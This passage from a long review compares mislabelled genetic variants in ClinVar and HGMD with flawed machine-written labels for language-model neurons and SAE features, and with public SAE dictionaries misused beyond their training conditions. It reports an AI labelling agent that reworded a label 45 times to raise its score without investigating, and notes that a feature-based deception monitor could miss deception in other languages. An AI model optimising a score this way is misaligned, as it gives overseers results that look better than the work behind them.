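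Stars show a record's review status. A record has no stars if the submitter gave no criteria, one if a single submitter did, and two if several submitters with criteria agree. Records reviewed by an expert panel get more. The stars don't measure how likely a variant is to cause disease, so a variant can have two stars when several laboratories agree that its effect is uncertain.

The variant A135T in the gene *MMAB* shows how a harmless variant can be labelled as a cause of disease. Articles from 2002 and 2006 described two patients with a severe metabolic disease who both had the same three variants in this gene, including A135T. Both articles reported that A135T was absent from their comparison groups, but neither gave the ancestry of those groups. The reference work GeneReviews listed A135T in a table, and in 2016 a partly automated process copied it into ClinVar as pathogenic.

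A135T has a frequency of about 1% in people of African ancestry. The disease requires two faulty copies, so a fully penetrant variant this common would by itself cause about one case in 10,000 births (0.01 × 0.01). The disease occurs in fewer than one in 50,000, and is not known to be more common in people of African ancestry. One testing company later classified the variant as uncertain because of its frequency, and two others classified it as benign. The original submission stayed in ClinVar, but the record's overall status changed to "conflicting".

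Sharo and colleagues measured the effect of such changes using 2,504 adults from the 1000 Genomes Project, all well enough to give consent. They counted how many had DNA that, according to ClinVar or HGMD, should have caused one of 48 metabolic diseases for which California screens newborns. Together, these diseases affect about one birth in 3,200, so the expected number was less than one.

| Variants counted as disease-causing | People flagged, 2014 | People flagged, 2020 | Flagged per 1,000 listed variants, 2020 |
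|---|---|---|---|
| ClinVar: pathogenic or likely pathogenic | 8 | 1 | 0.22 |
| HGMD: disease-causing | 37 | 11 | 1.9 |
| HGMD: disease-causing, including doubtful | 126 | 157 | 25 |

The rate at which ClinVar flagged people, per listed variant, fell by 97%. The one person it still flagged had a variant linked to a disease that can first appear in adulthood, so that label may be right. In 2014, 25 of the 37 people flagged by HGMD's firmer category had African ancestry and none had European ancestry.

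Sharo and colleagues think ClinVar improved more because it reclassified variants labelled as disease-causing six times as often as HGMD did. This is plausible, but the databases also differ in their sources and contents, and the ClinVar counts are small. The test also detects only false positives, so a database could score well by leaving out variants that really cause disease.

Wrong labels can still spread, because the shared criteria let a laboratory count a known pathogenic variant at the same position in a protein as evidence that a new variant is pathogenic, and because many prediction programs learn from the databases. Sharo and colleagues describe this risk but don't report a case of it. *The Spectrum of Genetic Causes of Familial Hypercholesterolemia Phenotype* reports a different kind of error in ClinVar, where submitters had wrongly linked over 60% of the variants in the gene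 *APOB* to both high and low cholesterol.

### How often classifications change and who finds out

Published reclassification rates vary widely, partly because many laboratories don't recheck old results. *Variant classification changes over time in the clinical molecular diagnostic laboratory setting* (BMJ, 2024) reports that in Ontario's hereditary cancer clinics, laboratories had reassessed only 23.7% of variants and reclassified 7.2% of the total, or about 30% of those they reassessed.

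A hospital in Girona, Spain, reviewed all 1,425 variants that its heart clinic had reported from 2012 to 2021, apart from those it already considered benign. It found that 36% needed a new classification (Fernandez-Falgueras, Coll and colleagues, 2024, *The importance of variant reinterpretation in inherited cardiovascular diseases*). Of the 289 first reported as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, only 44% kept that status, while 39% became uncertain and 17% benign or likely benign. The hospital had classified every variant in that last group before the 2015 criteria appeared. The team recommends reviewing classifications every two years.

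Newer classifications seem much more stable. In The Scientist's *Genetic Variant Classification*, Yuya Kobayashi of the testing company Invitae says that only about 0.06% of the company's reclassifications switched a variant between harmful and harmless. But Invitae was judging its earlier classifications by its own later ones, so the figure would miss any error that its method repeated.

Patients aren't always told when a variant is reclassified. *Imprecision medicine* (2025) compared the health records of 5,158 patients at two American centres with ClinVar and found that at least 1.6% of the classifications in use were out of date. In 26 cases the testing laboratory had updated ClinVar but nobody had told the patient. Under official guidance, the laboratory, the doctor and the patient share responsibility for this. In the Brotman Baty Institute's *Imprecision Medicine* announcement, Andrew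 Stergachis, the study's corresponding author, objects that sharing the responsibility leaves no one responsible.

Manrai and colleagues worried that changed results would cause confusion and distrust. For *Not Forgotten*, Gupta, Park and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 patients whose variants had been reclassified. The patients wanted clearer and better-timed communication, but many took the new result as a sign that someone was still looking after them. The study could not include people who never heard about a change, and they might feel differently.

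### The cost of an uncertain label

Stricter criteria prevent false alarms but leave more variants in the uncertain class. *Rates and Classification of Variants of Uncertain Significance* (Chen, Facio and colleagues, 2023) covers 1.69 million people whom Invitae had tested since 2014. Of these people, 41% had at least one uncertain variant, and nearly a third had only uncertain variants. By 2022 the company had reclassified only 7.3% of the uncertain variants. About 80% of those moved to benign or likely benign, after an average of 31 months. The other 20% moved to pathogenic or likely pathogenic after an average of 22 months, which affected 17,206 people. These averages leave out every variant that was still uncertain, so the typical wait is longer.

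The uncertain label mattered for those 17,206 people because doctors should not base treatment on an uncertain variant or use it to test healthy relatives. *Genomic testing for RET in the clinic* gives this advice for a gene linked to inherited cancer. A family whose harmful variant is labelled uncertain can miss years of screening. Uncertain results were also more common per gene tested in most groups other than white patients. Many people now get no clear answer because of the same lack of data that once led to wrong labels for Black patients.

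How much evidence a label needs depends on what people will do with it. Suppose that acting on a harmless variant does an amount of harm H, and failing to act on a harmful one does an amount M. If p is the probability that the variant is harmful, acting is better on average when

$$p>\frac{H}{H+M}$$

The 2015 criteria require 90% confidence to label a variant "likely pathogenic". That is the right threshold for acting on a result if acting wrongly does nine times as much harm as wrongly failing to act. It might suit removing healthy organs, but it is far too strict for an extra heart scan. According to Kobayashi, many variants that laboratories call uncertain can already be classed as pathogenic or benign with more than 90% confidence.

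Some variants also fit poorly into a yes-or-no classification. *Partially functional hypomorphic missense variants in BRCA2 are reduced penetrance pathogenic variants* examines 70 variants that weaken the protein made by *BRCA2*, a gene linked to breast cancer, without disabling it. Of the 55 that were in ClinVar, 42 were listed only as uncertain. The study classified 14 of the 70 as likely pathogenic, but only one of those 14 had the same classification in ClinVar.

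Four laboratories now divide uncertain variants into subclasses by which way the evidence leans. Doctors and laboratory staff had asked for help deciding which variants to investigate first (Bennett 2024). Expert criteria for individual genes can also settle many uncertain cases, but they take a lot of work. ClinGen, an organisation that sets up expert panels to review genes and variants, had more than 120 panels and 2,700 contributors by April 2026 (Riggs 2026). When Sharo and colleagues counted a few years earlier, panels had reviewed ten or more variants in only 41 of over 3,000 disease genes.

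## Machine-written labels for neurons and features

Geneticists corrected many old variant labels once they could compare them with DNA from thousands of people. A label on a neuron or feature is much easier to check, because a researcher can test it by running the model on new text. Several teams have done this and found many labels that were too broad, incomplete or wrong. They also found that the usual scores are poor at identifying these labels.

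### How GPT-4 labelled the neurons of GPT-2

The standard labelling method comes from OpenAI. In May 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. A neuron is one of the model's own computing units, and its activation on each token is a single number. The method has three steps:

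1. Explain: GPT-4 reads passages on which the neuron was very active, with the activation beside each token, and writes a short description of what activates it.
2. Simulate: GPT-4 reads the description and a set of passages without their activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token.
3. Score: a program compares the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the two:

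$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here a_i is the real activation on token i, s_i is the simulated one, and the bars mark averages over all the tokens in the scoring passages. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Each neuron had ten scoring passages, five on which it was most active and five random ones.

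Most of the labels did badly on this test. Only about 1,700 (0.6%) scored 0.8 or more. The 400 neurons sampled in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) had an average score of 0.16. OpenAI's team knew that the labels had problems, and the credits in its paper record who first noticed that they were too broad.

### How the method reached Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia adapted OpenAI's code. According to its *oai_token-act-pair* page, Johnny Lin modified OpenAI's method to work with newer models. The prompts changed again in May 2025. According to Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* page, the labelling model now also saw the tokens that the feature most promotes, and had to write shorter labels without filler such as "phrases related to". Among the recent labels on that page, two different features are called "code" and a third is called "unclear".

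Neuronpedia shows the method and model beside each label, which is better provenance than many GenBank records have, but it stores whatever the labelling model writes. The page for neuron 2991 in the first layer of GPT-2 Small lists no known activations, so GPT-4 Turbo wrote that there was "not enough information for this neuron as all the activation values are zero". Neuronpedia stored this as the neuron's label, with the note "No Scores". Anyone reading the page would see that the model had produced no description, but a program that downloads the labels in bulk would treat the text as one unless someone had filtered it out.

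### An audit of the highest-scoring labels

The first thorough check of OpenAI's labels covered only the highest-scoring ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large collection of text for words that did activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those words fitted the label. The researchers checked the test sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid and removed the rest.

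On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the words that fitted its label (the precision), and 50% of the words that activated it fitted the label (the recall). For instance, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The labels were still far better than chance, since randomly chosen neurons almost never matched them. Within this group, higher-scoring labels were no more accurate, but all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, which left little room for a correlation.

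A label can also match a neuron's activity even if the neuron has no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, the team replaced a neuron's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, giving them their activations from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The team ran such tests on groups of neurons whose labels mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places, which together made up 27% of all labels.

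Changing the neurons that GPT-4's labels pointed to had about as much effect as changing random ones, except for neurons labelled as responding to numbers, which had a larger effect. Neurons that Huang and colleagues selected because their activity closely followed the relevant words had a much larger effect. So the model had groups of neurons that influenced these tasks, but the labels were a poor guide to them. The team tested only two tasks for each concept, so the labelled neurons might matter in other tasks. The team also found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, which suggests that part of the problem was labelling neurons one at a time.

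### Why ten passages miss rare exceptions

Huang and colleagues explain how a label can get a perfect score when half of what it covers is wrong. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five passages with the highest activations all contain "2000", so the simulated activations match the real ones. The mistake will normally show up only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If a share p of all passages contains it, the probability of this is

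$$1-(1-p)^5\approx 5p$$

If a fraction p of passages contain "2001", a scorer that tests m random passages has a 1 − (1 − p)^m chance of finding the mistake. When "2001" appears in one passage in 1,000, testing five passages gives only a 0.5% chance. The scorer would need 693 passages for an even chance and nearly 3,000 for a 95% chance.

The small comparison groups in the heart disease studies missed harmless variants for the same reason. But a researcher testing a label doesn't need a larger sample and can write sentences containing "2001", as Huang's team did. Without such sentences, labels that are too broad can score better than they should, much as an overpredicted enzyme annotation can pass a quick check.

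### Labels for SAE features

SAE training encourages each feature to stand for one thing, which should make features easier to label than neurons. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who worked together in the SPAR research programme, examined the first 50 features of one Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write new labels with EleutherAI's labelling software, Delphi, so the results don't directly measure the labels on Neuronpedia. They judged that 19 of the 50 labels failed:

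| Problem | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Described the input, although the feature mainly affects the output | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

One of the two wrong labels was "short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in the letter u. Most of the labels behind the 38% failure rate were therefore partly right or badly written. The seven labels describing the input were arguably wrong too, though, since they missed what the feature does. The sample was also small and not random.

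Interpretability researchers then labelled some of the same features by hand, testing their own prompts on Neuronpedia and changing the strength of features to see what the model would write. On the 27 features with labels from every method, the human labels scored much worse than Delphi's. In the detection test, where a language model uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature, the human labels averaged 58% and Delphi's 85%. For one feature, Delphi's label was just the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5%. The human label, which also included "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%.

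Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the human labels were better and lost points on the test for being thorough. More than 98% of a feature's activations are weaker than those at the top of its range, and these weaker activations look much less tidy. A label that covers them needs qualifications, which are hard for the scoring model to apply. This is plausible, but the experts had written their labels to meet Parkhamchuk and Payne's criteria, so the pair's preference for them isn't surprising. Some of the human labels may have lost points because they were wrong.

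### How much a score depends on the test

If careful labels can score worse than simple ones, it matters how much of a score comes from the label at all. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the labelling and scoring process while changing one step at a time. They used SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features in each experiment. For each change, they calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features:

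$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance is between features, and the second is between repeated scores for the same feature. A value of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time. A value of zero or below means that two scores for the same feature are no more alike than scores for two different features. The table shows results for three kinds of score, with Pythia first and Apertus second. Fuzzing is EleutherAI's test with highlighted tokens.

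| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| The random choice of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| The model writing the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Drawing new examples from the same texts changed the scores so much that a feature's score on one draw was a poor predictor of its score on the next. For simulation and detection, the ten best features in one draw were hardly more likely than chance to be among the ten best in another. Low agreement between draws can also mean that the features were all about equally easy to label, but ranking them would be meaningless in that case too. Score changes between text collections are harder to interpret, because some features respond mainly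 to one kind of text.

Averages were steadier, with the mean detection score on Pythia staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. However, SAE design accounted for at most 11% of the variation in any score, less than the other choices combined. If two papers report different scores for two SAE designs, the difference may come from how the tests were run.

Chen found a different weakness in the fuzzing scores stored on Neuronpedia. In passages where the feature is active, the software highlights only the tokens with fairly strong activations. In inactive passages it highlights random tokens, and it sets their number by counting all the active tokens in the active passages, including the weak ones. Across 500 features of GPT-2 Small, the inactive passages therefore had an average of 3.6 highlighted tokens, compared with 1.9 in the active passages. A rule that only counts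 highlighted tokens had an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the label.

The rule had one advantage, because Chen built into it the number of tokens that the software highlights in inactive passages. A second rule without this information still scored 0.902 on 500 other GPT-2 features, compared with 0.844 for the language models, but its lead on a small set of Gemma features was uncertain.

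The language models don't seem to have exploited the flaw much. When Chen rebuilt the passages so that the number and position of the highlights no longer revealed the answer, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy barely changed. Chen also found no proof that the flaw had put features in the wrong order. In a separate simulation test on new passages, scores averaged 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels swapped between features, so the labels do contain information about their features. But an accuracy of 0.84 is less impressive because a program that ignores the label can score higher.

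### High scores for models that have learned nothing

Even a reliable score would show only that a label predicts when a feature is active, and the feature itself may reflect little of what the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) showed this by comparing two sets of SAEs. One set was trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The other was trained on versions of the same models in which all or most of the parameters were random, so these versions had learned almost nothing. Llama 3.1 70B labelled and scored 100 features from each SAE.

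For the largest model, features from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained one. The gap was wider for the smallest models. As a control, the team gave a trained model random noise in place of each token's usual representation, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The high-scoring labels could still be correct. A random network still passes on information about which token it is reading, so an SAE can find features that respond to a single word, and a label naming that word will predict the activations very well. Features in the random models tended to respond to only one or a few different tokens, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety. It may therefore be useful to report the number of different tokens that activate a feature alongside the score, though Heap and colleagues don't consider this number a direct measure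 of how abstract a feature is.

### Accurate labels that mislead

A label can fit a feature's examples and still mislead readers, for instance when many other features share it. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand for an earlier study. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" was the label of 101 features in 18 layers. On average, a reader who knew only the label would be about as uncertain as if choosing among seven features. The usual scores can't reveal this because they compare a label with one feature at a time.

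McCann expects machine-written labels to be at least as repetitive, but did not test any. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) provides some evidence against this. Of the 140 features it looked up on Neuronpedia, 113 had labels, and 111 of those labels were different. But these features all came from the same layer, and labels with different wording can mean the same thing.

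A label can also mislead readers if the feature doesn't respond to everything the label describes. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this without using labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a feature, asked for ten similar ones and counted how many of the new passages activated it. They started with 10,000 features from a very large Gemma Scope dictionary and kept the 2,061 that were common enough to test and still responded to shortened passages. Of these, 1,347 had a label score of at least 0.9, and only 82 of those (6%) were active on half of the new passages or fewer.

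The new passages seem to have been a fair test. Human raters saw 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature and couldn't tell 79% of them from the originals, compared with 83% for genuine examples. Tian and colleagues found that most features did well, although Parkhamchuk and Payne cite the study as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. The true share of unreliable features may be higher than 6%, because the study's selection probably favoured simple ones.

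The problem is worse in languages that the model has seen less often. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma 3 27B with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert between them without changing a word. Karne chose features whose labels described a topic and that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation. The table shows how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

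| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 21.0% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 21.5% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 24.1% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 30.1% |

The gap between English and Serbian is somewhat exaggerated, because every feature had already responded to the sentence in English and Russian. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian alphabets. In layer 53, features missed 25.6% of the sentences in Latin script and 34.6% in Cyrillic. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a Polish skier in every version except Serbian Cyrillic. The labels mostly fitted the examples on their own pages, so a reader would have no warning of these misses. Someone using a feature labelled "deception" to monitor a model could miss the same deception in another language.

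### Bad labels or bad features

In the last two studies, the fault may lie with the feature rather than the label. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built to help researchers distinguish faulty features from faulty labels. Three experts used it to examine a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 16,384 features. Each feature had three labels from different models, and two of those labels came from Neuronpedia. Each expert classified roughly 100 features by hand in a session of about two hours, and software extended the judgements to the rest.

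The experts classed 45% to 51% of the features as well explained. Around 45% responded to such a mixture of passages that no label could have described them. Only 5% to 9% had a clear pattern that the labels missed. If this is right, better labelling would fix only a small share of the failures.

The percentages are rough, because the software's judgements often disagreed with a reference set that one of the tool's developers had compiled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. But the experts' hand classifications support the same conclusion. Each expert found at least twice as many features without a pattern as features whose pattern the labels had missed. A rule based mainly on scores was much worse at finding the features without a pattern, and put 58% of those in the reference set in the well-explained group.

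### Attempts to write better labels

Random passages rarely expose a label that is too broad, so several researchers have suggested testing labels on passages that almost fit. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an AI agent that wrote examples that should activate a feature, similar ones that shouldn't, and unusual cases designed to prove its own label wrong. The agent correctly labelled some features that Delphi had mislabelled. For example, Delphi attributed one feature to the word "on", while the agent identified that it responds to nouns connected with television. But the agent's average score was 81.6%, slightly below Delphi's 83.8%, and it cost between 0.39 and 1.70 US dollars per feature.

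The scores may understate the benefit, since they penalised the careful human labels too. They also affected how the agent worked. In one run, it tested four theories about a feature, then reworded the label 45 times to gain 2% on the score without investigating further.

For features that mainly affect the output, showing the labelling model which tokens they promote should help. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of features are like this. Neuronpedia's prompts have included these tokens since May 2025, but its description of the change doesn't compare the old and new labels. The agent could look up the same tokens and change a feature's strength to see the effect, but it rarely did so because the score didn't reward it.

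*SAEExplainer* (2026) tests a label by checking whether texts written from it activate the feature. In two of its examples, Neuronpedia's labels failed this test completely. One label described instructions for web development, but the feature responded to the programming language Dart. The other described third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Texts based on the paper's new labels activated both features more strongly than any example on Neuronpedia. This is good evidence that these two labels were misleading, but two selected examples can't show how common the problem is.

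Researchers have also started to generate descriptions directly from a model's activations instead of from examples. Natural language autoencoders, which appeared in 2026, translate a whole list of activations into text. Karne warns that such descriptions could fail in unfamiliar languages, as labels do, but did not test them, so it is unclear whether they would label features more reliably.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a related method for single features in *SAEVerbalizer*. They added a feature's direction to the activations of a Gemma 3 model and trained the model to write the label. The training labels came from Neuronpedia and vary a lot in reliability, so a language model first removed those that were vague or poorly supported. After training on 48,000 labels, the best version wrote labels that agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% of new features, and for 56% in a test set that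 had passed a stricter filter.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove a label correct, because the reference labels are themselves guesses based on examples. DeepECtransformer's test had the same weakness, since its training and test annotations came from one database. A systematic mistake in Neuronpedia's labels could pass through the filter into the new model and then count as a correct answer in the test, though nobody has shown that this happened.

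### Papers that rely on hosted labels

Apart from serving as training data, hosted labels are most often used to explain results. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) sorts features by whether they respond to characters' actions, events or settings, and supports this grouping with Neuronpedia's labels, which labelling models had written earlier from other texts. A classifier that saw only the labels recovered the three groups better than chance, and tests that changed the features gave partial support. Beating chance is a low standard, but it shows that the labels carried some information about the groups.

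Other papers have found the labels less useful. *Follow the Features* (2026), which uses features to choose training examples for language models, looked up its four most important features on Neuronpedia. Three had no recorded activations to check a label against, and one of those had no label either. The fourth had a label and activations, but its strongest activations were on spaces before numbers and the apostrophes in words like "Let's", which did not clearly fit the label. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, the features came from a model that was grading summaries, but the labels mostly mentioned numbers and code. Those labels may be correct, since the model was about to write a numerical grade.

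These papers told their readers about the problems. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, was more cautious still and used Neuronpedia's labels only to cross-check its own. None of these papers is a clear example of a wrong hosted label leading to a false conclusion, and no known published correction blames such a label. This is weak evidence that the labels have done no harm, because a wrong label can go unnoticed until someone tests the feature again.

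## Public dictionaries used outside the conditions they were trained for

A researcher can replace a bad label without changing the feature it describes, but faults in the dictionary itself are harder to repair because many users can't afford to train a new one. A dictionary in the form of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from one model's activations on one kind of text, and it may work badly on longer texts or on another version of the model. Other faults arise during training and affect everyone who downloads the SAE.

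### Dictionaries that fail after 128 tokens

In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Joseph Bloom (2024) released 12 SAEs for GPT-2 Small, one for the input to each layer. Each has 24,576 features, and Bloom trained each on 300 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

To test an SAE, Bloom replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well GPT-2 then predicted the next token. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower is better. GPT-2 Small's loss is about 3.3 without an SAE and stayed below 3.6 with any one of Bloom's SAEs in place.

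Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, repeated the test on two of the dictionaries with different code and got much worse results:

| Layer | Bloom | Marks, first test | Marks, OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 5.95 | 6.45 |
| 7 | 3.45 | 4.29 | 4.38 |

At a loss of 3.3, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 3.7%, compared with about 0.16% at a loss of 6.45.

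Marks thought it equally likely that either of them had a bug. Bloom suspected that Marks had used the wrong activations, different texts or a lot of padding (filler tokens that bring short texts up to a fixed length). But Marks had already checked that two software libraries produced the same activations, and switching to OpenWebText did not close the gap.

Bloom then tried the comparison the other way round and loaded one of Marks's own dictionaries, which at first performed very badly. Bloom's code subtracts a fixed list of numbers, the decoder bias, from the activations before encoding them:

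$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x-b_{dec})+b_{enc}\big)$$

Marks's code did not seem to subtract the bias, and the dictionary gave reasonable results once Bloom cancelled the subtraction, so Bloom at first hoped that this was the whole problem. But Marks's code did subtract the bias, in a less obvious place, and Marks had confirmed that Bloom's dictionaries gave the same outputs in both programs. Bloom withdrew the explanation after trying the supposed fix on all of Marks's dictionaries of this type and finding that it helped only some of them.

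Logan Riggs, a third researcher, found the real cause. Bloom had trained and tested the dictionaries on texts of 128 tokens, and they became much less accurate beyond that length. Marks had used longer texts, and cutting them to 128 tokens produced results that matched Bloom's, so both sets of numbers had been right. Marks warned that if people used the dictionaries on ordinary texts, "things will go off the rails pretty quickly".

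Another reason the two researchers' figures for reconstruction error had differed was that Bloom's code divided the squared error by a measure of how much the activations vary, and Marks's did not. As a result, Bloom's figure for one of Marks's dictionaries was better than any that Marks had reported. Both had also averaged the squared errors over the entries in each list of activations, although the usual definition sums them. This made the errors look 768 times too small for GPT-2 Small and 512 times too small for Marks's model, a small version of Pythia.

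A follow-up test later that month ran the dictionaries on texts of 1,024 tokens. Past the 128th token, they reconstructed the activations badly and stopped being sparse. The early layers were affected most, while the last ones still worked fairly well up to about 200 tokens. The overall size of the activations hardly changed from one position to the next, so a change in size can't explain the failure.

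The way GPT-2 records word order probably contributes. GPT-2 adds a separate learned list of numbers for each position in the text, and the training data for an SAE trained on 128-token texts doesn't include the lists for later positions. Pythia uses rotary embeddings instead, and Marks's Pythia dictionaries kept working beyond 128 tokens. But Marks had also trained on texts of varying length, which might have helped. The explanation is most convincing for the first dictionary, whose input contains only the token and its position. Position makes up a much smaller part of the activations in later layers.

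Other dictionaries handle long texts much better. He et al. trained the Llama Scope SAEs on texts of 1,024 tokens and tested them on texts of 8,192. In the last 1,024 tokens, reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features rose only from 50 to 55. Llama 3.1 uses rotary embeddings too, but the longer training texts may also have helped.

Bloom's dictionaries had one bug, in a technique for reviving features that never activate. A reader noticed it the night after the release. Bloom added a note at the top of the post, ran further tests and reported that the dictionaries were still quite good. The notes at the top of the post don't mention the 128-token limit. Bloom's model card on Hugging Face, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, gives the learning rate, the sparsity penalty and the number of training tokens, but not the length of the training texts.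 A user can find the limit on Neuronpedia's *6-RES-JB* page, which lists "Context Size 128" among the settings of the layer-6 dictionary.

### How later papers used the GPT-2 dictionaries

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) calls these dictionaries the "de-facto reference release" for GPT-2 Small. It uses the layer-8 dictionary on prompts of about 15 to 25 tokens, well within the limit. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) takes its input features from one of Bloom's dictionaries and trains its own SAEs on 64-token texts, so it probably stays within the limit too.

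*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) applies the layer-6 dictionary to 78,749 tokens of artificial text, including code, emails and passages in several languages. Its list of experimental settings gives the total number of tokens but not the length of each text, so it is harder to tell whether any text was longer than 128 tokens. If some were, the loss of sparsity could have changed which features were studied, because the paper kept only features that were active on between 0.1% and 98% of tokens.

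*Shaped SAEs* (2026) compares a new SAE design with Bloom's layer-7 dictionary. It gives the dictionary's average number of active features as about 62 in one place and about 54 in another. Bloom had reported 57, and Marks had measured 59 and 65 on longer texts. Researchers usually try to compare SAEs that have the same number of active features, but that number depends on the texts they measure it on.

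Some papers also credit the wrong source. The person who added Bloom's dictionaries to Neuronpedia did not know how to cite them and named them RES-JB, for "Residuals by Joseph Bloom". Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues kept that name but credited the dictionary to a collection called "open-sae-soup". *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) makes the opposite mistake and credits Bloom with a family of 96 SAEs that Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists under OpenAI's name. The paper used copies hosted on Bloom's Hugging Face account, which probably explains the mistake. Readers who follow a wrong credit are less likely to find the discussion of the 128-token limit.

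The limit on text length is a well-established fault in a shared artifact, but nobody has shown that it damaged later results, including those in these papers.

### Gemma Scope's file names and the chat model

A dictionary's file name can also mislead users. Arthur Conmy, who helped create Gemma Scope, proposed adding a warning to the introductory page of one of its Hugging Face collections. In the proposal, *Update README.md*, he warned of "small labelling issues" and said that some SAEs appeared twice. "Labelling" probably refers to the SAEs' names, not to descriptions of their features.

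The proposed warning did not identify the affected SAEs, and it is unclear whether Google DeepMind adopted it or how long the problem lasted. If two SAEs listed with different sparsity were identical files, a researcher who checked a result on both would run the same test twice and could mistake the agreement for confirmation. No known study made this mistake.

In *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, another user, ShayanShamsi, described applying a dictionary trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the chat version. The base version has learned only to continue text, while the chat version has had further training to follow instructions. The dictionary's file name gave an average of 68 active features per token, but the user counted 5,245 on the first token and an average of about 105 on the other 82 tokens. These counts included only features with a strength above 1, so the full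 numbers may have been higher.

A Google maintainer replied that this was expected. Activations are generally larger in the chat model, so more features become active. In a Gemma Scope SAE, a feature with encoder weights w and bias b is active when w·x + b exceeds its threshold θ. If the chat model multiplies all its activations by s, the condition becomes

$$w\cdot x>\frac{\theta-b}{s}$$

This is easier to satisfy when θ − b is positive and s is greater than 1. The usual size of the base model's activations is built into the released files. Lieberum and colleagues scaled the activations to a standard size for training, then adjusted the finished SAEs so that users wouldn't have to scale activations themselves. This is convenient for the base model, but it means the SAE does not adapt to a model with larger activations.

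The reply did not discuss the first token, which probably has a different explanation. That token is normally the start-of-text marker, which Gemma Scope's training data leaves out. Including it here raises the average from 105 active features to 167.

The maintainer also linked to a post arguing that SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models. A base-model dictionary may therefore still be useful with the chat model, although the number in its file name no longer applies. The user had a better option, because Gemma Scope includes a dictionary of about the same size that Lieberum and colleagues trained on the chat model at the same layer.

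### Too few or too many active features

Even someone who uses a dictionary as intended inherits the choices made in training. One of these is L0, the number of features that should be active on an average token. More active features give better reconstruction and fewer make the result easier to read, so researchers often treat L0 as a matter of preference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that a wrong L0 makes the features wrong.

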